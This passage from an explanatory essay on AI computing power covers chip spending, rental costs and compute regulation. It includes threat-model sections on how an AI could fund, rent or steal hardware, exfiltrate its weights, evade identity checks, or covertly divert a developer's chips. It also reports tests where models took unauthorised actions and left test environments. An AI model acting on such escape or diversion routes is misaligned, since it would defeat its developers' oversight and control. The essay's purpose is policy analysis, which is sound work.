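Epoch AI predicted that these delays would soon slow the growth of compute, since investors would want to see results from one round of building before paying for a much larger one. So far, investors have been less cautious. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and the industry's spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year.

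Electricity and construction workers are harder to find than money. 龙 reports that Amazon has 13.9 gigawatts of data centres running and another 44 in development in the United States. The company is so short of plumbers and electricians in West Texas that it is paying for housing where workers can live for two or three years.

Anthropic's growth shows how quickly a company can obtain computing power that others have already built. Its spending on compute reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second and nearly $10 billion in the third. Part of the increase came from renting all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Higher rental prices may also account for some of it. Even so, spending tripled in half a year, much faster than the table suggests at this scale.

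Few customers could do the same, because the largest companies reserve capacity long before it exists. Anthropic has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, in contracts that run to 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). By the end of June, it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026).

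Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange computing capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. To avoid committing to more than it can pay for, the company plans for growth near the low end of what it thinks possible. Because these deals are made so far ahead, buyers have already claimed much of the world's new capacity for the next few years. An AI system, like any other new buyer, would have to compete for the rest.

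### Earning money and renting

Yudkowsky's law-abiding AI paid for its hardware by selling a service. In mid-October 2026, cloud companies charged about $2.74 an hour for an H100 in completed deals and advertised a median price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Renting 10,000 H100s at those prices would cost $240 million to $309 million a year. Newer chips do more work but cost more to rent. Ten thousand B200s would cost $834 million a year at the late-November price of $9.52 an hour reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

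For $240 million, the AI could run about 310,000 copies of the 70-billion-parameter model for a year, or do about 10^26 FLOP of training in just over a year. By then, the leading companies would probably have moved on to much larger training runs.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that selling AI work can pay for a lot of hardware. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, even though it used some of that compute for research. Yudkowsky's guess that an AI could pay its bills by working for customers on half its machines was therefore reasonable, at least for a company with one of the best models.

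Suppose an independent AI could match that result from the start. It rents one server with eight H100s for $16,000 a month, earns 2.07 times the rent, and spends all of that on renting more servers the next month. It would reach 1,250 servers, or 10,000 chips, in about ten months.

The ten-month estimate is very optimistic. The AI would have to multiply its sales 1,250-fold in that time, to about $500 million a year, without a known name, a sales force or legal standing to sign contracts. The calculation also leaves out Anthropic's expenses other than compute. If the AI earned only 1.2 times what it spent on servers, it would need more than three years.

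Small amounts of hardware would be much easier to pay for. A thousand H100s cost about $66,000 a day to rent. An AI with a few million dollars could keep them for a month or two, if it could pass a cloud company's checks on new customers.

### Taking machines without permission

An AI could steal computing time instead of paying for it. To get started outside its developer's control, it would need to obtain a copy of its weights, find somewhere to run them, and keep them running after people started looking for it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, introduced *RepliBench*, a benchmark for these skills. Its 86 tasks, in 20 families, cover obtaining money and computing power, copying weights out of a developer's systems, starting up on new machines, and staying on them for a long time.

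The institute tested five leading models and judged that none was a credible threat. The models could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed more than half the time on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each task, and on nine of the 20 when given the hardest versions.

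Counting a model as successful if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts makes it look much more reliable than it is. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. In the real world, an early failure could alert the people in charge. An AI would also have to get through every stage in turn, and with an 80% chance at each of four stages, it would succeed 41% of the time.

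The UK AI Security Institute tested newer models in the third quarter of 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the five best were strongest at the early stages, obtaining compute and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. Models have improved a great deal since, so these results probably understate what the best ones can do now.

The tests also took place in a closed environment with simulated versions of services such as payment companies and cloud providers. They covered each skill separately, and no model had to do the whole job from start to finish. The institute therefore treats a low score as evidence that a model can't replicate by itself, but doesn't treat a high score as proof that it can, and a high score also doesn't show that a model would try.

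In August 2026 the institute reviewed 122 runs of cybersecurity tests with seven models and found 19 actions that the tests did not allow. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). The test conditions were deliberately permissive, with internet access and no misuse filters. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left test environments and entered other systems.

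These cases make it harder to assume that an AI would stay where its developer put it, but they are much weaker evidence that it could gather a lot of hardware. Breaking into a system briefly takes different skills from running a large model on thousands of stolen chips for months, and none of the results above shows a model doing the latter.

### What would limit a secret expansion

An AI trying to expand secretly would have to take chips that somebody else is using. AI chips cost too much to leave idle once they have power, and nearly every one has a paying customer or a queue of experiments. A home computer in a botnet may sit idle for most of the day, so its owner may never notice an intruder. But if an intruder used a thousand of a customer's H100s for a week, the customer could be billed about $460,000 or find that its own work had stopped.

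An AI that rented a thousand chips on the open market under a false identity would not attract attention, because that is a tiny part of the market. Much larger rentals would. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, and Epoch AI thinks that demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. An AI that tried to rent a million chips would have a similar effect on prices, and it would have to negotiate with the few companies that own that many.

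A large group of chips is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. OpenAI's chips needed 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. Ten thousand H100 equivalents would use as much electricity as 8,600 average American homes, and a million would need more than a gigawatt. An AI could hide its power use by renting chips in an ordinary data centre, but it could not secretly build a large data centre of its own.

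At first, a hidden AI with a thousand chips could run thousands of copies of itself, which might earn money, write software or break into more systems. But training a better model on those chips would take years, so the AI would have to improve in other ways or find far more hardware. Meanwhile, its developer and its rivals would have hundreds of times as many chips and would be adding more every month. If they could run equally good models, they could use far more copies to find it.

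An AI might do better to stay inside its developer's data centres. One per cent of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 17,000 H100s, which would cost more than $400 million a year to rent. An AI that already ran much of the company's research could divert that much computing power without copying its weights elsewhere, earning money or passing an identity check. The developer's experiments would take slightly longer, and whether anyone found out why would depend on how closely the company tracked what each chip was doing.

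## What this means for rules on computing power

Governments already regulate AI partly through the computing power it uses. Most of these rules predate large teams of AI agents, and each rests on an assumption about what extra compute does. A rule based on training compute, for example, rests on the assumption that training largely determines how capable a model will be, regardless of how many copies later run.

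### Why regulators count compute

The usual case for rules on computing power comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024). A large training run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to provide chips, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. Officials can measure compute and check the figures they receive. A few companies dominate several steps of chip production, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms. Sastry and colleagues argue that all this helps governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to develop it, and enforce their rules.

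The argument for rules on computing power is strongest for the biggest clusters, because a building with 100,000 chips is hard to hide. An order to rent 1,000 chips looks much like any other customer's order, even though those chips could run about 31,000 copies of a model with 70 billion parameters.

Compute is also only an indirect measure of ability. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), it has been a reasonable one because a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. Nobody has found an equally reliable relationship between the number of copies of a model and what they can achieve together.

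### Training thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks from the model, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but enforcement started only on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

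California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

A small model can stay under both thresholds and still do a lot as a team. Suppose a developer trains a model with 27 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little over half the European threshold and about a seventeenth of the American one. Yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments, teams built from a model this size beat an equally expensive group of frontier agents on four of eight tasks.

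Adding the compute used to run the model would not fix this. A hundred copies that each write 50 tokens a second for 12 hours produce 216 million tokens. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, that takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or two millionths of the training compute. Even a million copies would have to write continuously for 25 days to match the training compute. A threshold on the combined total would therefore not cover the team of 100, but a popular model could pass it by answering ordinary questions for enough people.

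The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rules based on a training-compute threshold may fail if extra compute at the time of use can make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. He also sees a limit to the danger, because many ways of using more compute reach a plateau. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might find no good use for most of it.

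Experiments on agent teams support Ord's claim about the plateau, since 20 agents working independently achieved most of what 100 did. But letting agents share their findings improved the results without changing the model's weights. Better coordination between agents can therefore make a model more useful long after its developer has calculated the training compute.

Ord suggests that a second, lower threshold alongside 10^26 FLOP might save the approach. A lower threshold would catch models like the one in the example, but also many that pose little risk. It would make most sense if it brought lighter duties or applied only to developers who also run the model on a very large scale.

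### What counts as training

Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer who trains a model on private synthetic data must include in the total the compute used to generate that data, including any data the developer discards. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

The total leaves out the compute used to test a finished model and to train any parent model used in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A small model can therefore gain abilities from a huge training run that its own total doesn't include.

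The Commission also doesn't count exploratory research if it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". It is unclear whether this exemption still applies if AI agents run the experiments, draw the conclusions and write the next training program. This could matter a lot, because final training runs account for only a minority of companies' spending on research compute.

Most of the political pressure has been to raise the threshold. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, also supported revising it and giving developers a way to show that a particular model doesn't belong in the "systemic" category.

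The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. It put a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

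A higher threshold would give officials fewer models to examine, but it would also exempt more of the models that work well in teams. Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. If training efficiency triples each year, a developer can match a 10^25 FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

These weaknesses matter less if the threshold only decides which models officials look at first. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds growing agreement among researchers that thresholds are useful for this, but that governments also need rules for how models run. A developer can estimate the compute for a training run before starting it, but can't test what the model can do until some version of it exists. The Commission accepts compute estimates that are off by up to 30%. European law already treats the threshold partly as a first filter, since the Commission can also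 designate a model below it that meets other criteria.

### Rules for cloud companies

Rules on renting out chips can cover running a model as well as training it. The United States has changed its approach to these rules several times.

US export controls long prevented Chinese companies from buying the best chips but not from renting them in other countries. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of these controls, decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export.

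In January 2024 the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large models. Later that year it proposed that American developers report very large training runs and clusters. Neither proposal was final in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirements.

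*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule, now restricts the renting of computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if they know the centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days.

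The amount of computing power that counts as significant is surprisingly small, at roughly 750 H100 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000.

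At 30% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need about 17 months for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. But they could run more than 23,000 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model. The threshold is therefore far more demanding than the training thresholds, and it suits a rule about running many copies. BIS intends it to cover both training and running models.

The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that US data centres provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that share, and may be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's best Blackwell chips by the end of 2026. That chip count is very uncertain, ranging from 10,000 to 200,000, but even the low end is far above the limit for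 overseas data centres.

Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act. The act would let the government extend export controls to remote use of American technology that could seriously threaten national security, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, where it went to the Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. It was still in Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS, a policy institute, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

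| US measure | Main effect | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and training reports for foreign cloud customers | Cloud companies would verify customers and report large training runs | Proposed in January 2024; Trump revoked the order behind the reports a year later |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Worldwide licences for advanced chips and some model weights | Issued in January 2025, never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
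| Conditions on chip sales to China | Buyers must screen their own remote users | Final rule, January 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would let BIS control remote access more broadly | Passed by the House in January 2026 |
| Cloud Security Act | Would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |

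The condition on chip sales comes from a rule in the Federal Register. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act.

These measures mainly target foreign companies and governments, and none was designed to stop an AI from renting chips for itself. For that purpose, it would be more useful to check the identity of every customer who wants more than a few hundred chips, whatever their nationality. The models that the UK AI Security Institute tested in 2025 struggled to pass identity checks, but newer ones may do better, so the checks would have to improve too.

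### Counting across many sites

Training thresholds apply to a model, so in principle the location of the chips does not matter. The European Commission guidelines also cover models made by merging or averaging several sets of weights, which is how DiLoCo combines the work of different sites. The developer must count the compute used to train the weights it combined.

A developer's report of how much computing power it used for a training run is harder to check when the run is spread across several sites. For a single large data centre, officials can compare the report with the site's electricity use and chip purchases. If several companies in several countries own the sites, no single owner's records cover the whole run, so authorities would have to share information, some of it commercially sensitive.

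Rules that apply to individual data centres need to define when several sites count as one. The American executive order that Trump revoked covered clusters of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, in a single data centre. The new export rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities connected so that they can share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. This fits current technology better, because distant data centres can now train one model together.

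So far, the largest models trained over the public internet have used only about a twentieth of the European compute threshold. But running copies of a finished model requires little communication between sites, so officials would learn more about very large agent teams from records of who rents chips than from records of how the chips are connected.

### Compute that laboratories use themselves

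A software intelligence explosion would not require cloud customers or new chips. The first sign might be a developer moving chips from serving customers to running AI systems that do research, which a count of the company's chips would not reveal.

California's law comes closest to covering this. It requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. But it doesn't require them to report how much compute their AI researchers use. The European Commission considers it a serious incident if a model copies its weights out of the developer's systems. That would cover an AI that escaped those systems, but not one that did research inside them.

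A useful report would separate the compute used to run AI researchers from the compute used for their experiments. It would also state how many agents run at once and how much of the research they direct. Anthropic has proposed publishing some of this information. If a company could reassign its chips in a day, yearly averages would be of little use, and a regulator would need frequent reports and some way to check them against the company's own records of chip use.

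A government could also limit this use, but limiting the number of AI copies doing research might achieve little. In Davidson and Houlden's equation, if compute for experiments is fixed, halving the number of copies would slow progress by only 19%, and halving the pace of progress would require removing nine out of ten copies. Trammell thinks the company could already have more copies than it can keep usefully busy, in which case removing the surplus would have no effect.

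A limit on compute for experiments would probably slow progress more. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of that compute, as in the simplest version of the CES formula, cutting the compute by three-quarters would halve the pace. But researchers also use experiments to test whether a model is safe, so a limit would need an exemption for safety research. It would be hard to decide which experiments qualify, because many would help researchers make a model both safer and more capable.

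### Costs for privacy, competition and research

Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed rules on compute could harm privacy and the economy, and concentrate power. The risk to privacy depends on how much a regulator needs to know. A cloud company can report how many chips a customer rents, and for how long, without looking at the customer's data, but finding out what the customer uses the chips for is more intrusive.

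The new American rule shows how hard this is to avoid. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that people see online, because BIS considers them less dangerous. To use the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer is running. Reports on internal research could also reveal a company's most valuable methods, the kind of risk that led Anthropic to redact METR's evidence. A government agency that collected these reports from every leading company would be an attractive target for spies.

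Compliance is also cheaper per customer for a large company. For almost 20 years, cloud companies have built their procedures on the understanding that renting out computing power is not an export. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) predicts that the bill will significantly disrupt them. The few companies that own most of the world's AI compute can hire staff to handle compliance, but a small cloud company may turn away foreign customers instead.

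The choice of threshold matters a great deal for academic research. At October 2026 rental prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $25 million on H100s, and one of 10^26 FLOP about $250 million. Very few universities could afford either. But renting 750 H100s for a day costs only about $49,000, so if a government applied the export rule's threshold to every customer, many research groups and start-ups would have to identify themselves and perhaps explain their work. An identity check would be a small burden for them, but waiting several months for a licence could stop a project.

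### Would a pause make the later jump larger?

Some people want governments to pause the development of more capable AI. A common objection is that hardware would pile up in the meantime. When the pause ended, developers could use all of it at once, and AI would advance in one leap instead of many smaller steps. On this view, it is safer to keep the best AI systems running on a large share of the world's chips, so that little spare hardware is available when a breakthrough happens.

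The size of the leap after a pause depends on which activities the pause stops. If developers stopped training larger models for two years but the world's stock of AI compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the stock would be about 11 times as large when they resumed. If research also continued to improve training methods threefold a year, developers could train with about 100 times as much effective compute as before the pause. Without a pause, they would reach the same point through a series of intermediate models, and people would have time to learn from each one.

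These figures are probably too high, because a pause would reduce the demand for chips. Companies buy many of them to train better models or in the hope of running better models later. If no better models were coming, companies would still need chips to serve customers, but investors would have less reason to pay for so many new data centres.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject the objection in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think using up the available hardware would not keep progress gradual. An AI that needed much of the world's computing power might be clever enough to find far more efficient algorithms and chip designs, and the same hardware could soon run a thousand faster and smarter AIs. They see a lot of room for improvement because a human brain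 runs on about as much power as a light bulb, while a large data centre uses as much as a small city.

Like devrandom, they also point out that training itself creates an overhang, with or without a pause. This is the strongest part of their reply, because it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. It shows that racing ahead doesn't remove the overhang, but a pause that let the stock of chips grow 11-fold would still enlarge it by multiplying the number of copies by 11.

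The rest of the reply is about alignment, the problem of making AIs reliably care about what their designers want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AIs without understanding how to give them particular goals, and that building more AIs sooner doesn't solve this. Soares also argues that alignment research takes serial effort, with steps that have to be done one after another. If he is right, two extra years would help safety researchers more than a larger staff would. Supporters of faster development can answer that researchers learn most from studying advanced systems, so those two years would be less productive if the systems didn't improve.

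OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 to defend moving quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares note that he then hurried to build far more hardware, which makes the overhang worse. This is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI acted on the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

A government that took the overhang seriously could limit chips as well as training, by restricting how many chips factories make or data centres install. Both limits are easier to check than a ban on research, because few companies make the best chips and large data centres are hard to hide. If the stock of chips stayed constant during a two-year pause and only training methods improved, developers would end the pause with about nine times as much effective compute as they had at the start, compared with 100 times if the stock had grown too. The worst design would let companies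 keep buying chips but ban their use, because all the new hardware would be idle and ready to use when the ban ended.

Limiting chips would cost much more than pausing training. It would also restrict the many uses of existing models, from medicine to programming, and countries that did not take part could catch up. Most of the supply chain is in a few allied countries, but China is developing its own chips, and American companies would have a strong reason to oppose an agreement that left China out.

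Companies could also slow development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said the AI industry must slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). He wants independent evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law, which could otherwise prevent rival companies from coordinating on safety. If companies trained new models less often but kept using their chips, people would still see intermediate models. But the stock of chips could keep growing, and each new model would be a bigger step than the last unless the companies also agreed to build fewer data centres.

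### The tools each position favours

If AI capability jumped suddenly, rules that rely on reacting to reports would be of little use, because everything important could happen between two reports. The most useful measures would be in place beforehand: customer checks that make it hard for an AI to rent hardware, strong protection for model weights, and limits on the number of chips in the world. A threshold for training compute would help only if developers needed permission before crossing it, whereas current thresholds mostly require risk assessments and disclosure.

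If the main danger is a research-driven acceleration, a few companies hold the most important information. Frequent reports on their AI researchers and experiments would matter more than rules for cloud customers. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 40% chance of three years of AI progress in four months, so a regulator that received yearly reports could easily miss the entire acceleration. Limits on compute for experiments would be the strongest tool, but only if researchers can't learn from smaller experiments as easily as Davidson thinks.

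If growth is slower, training thresholds are more useful, because extra copies of a small model soon add little and officials have time to update the thresholds. There is also less reason to accept the drawbacks of limiting chips. But Trammell's parallelisation ceiling depends on tools and methods, and a better way to divide up research could make a company's existing copies far more productive without any extra computation. A regulator would have to test what teams of agents can do, and repeat the tests as methods improve, to notice such a change.
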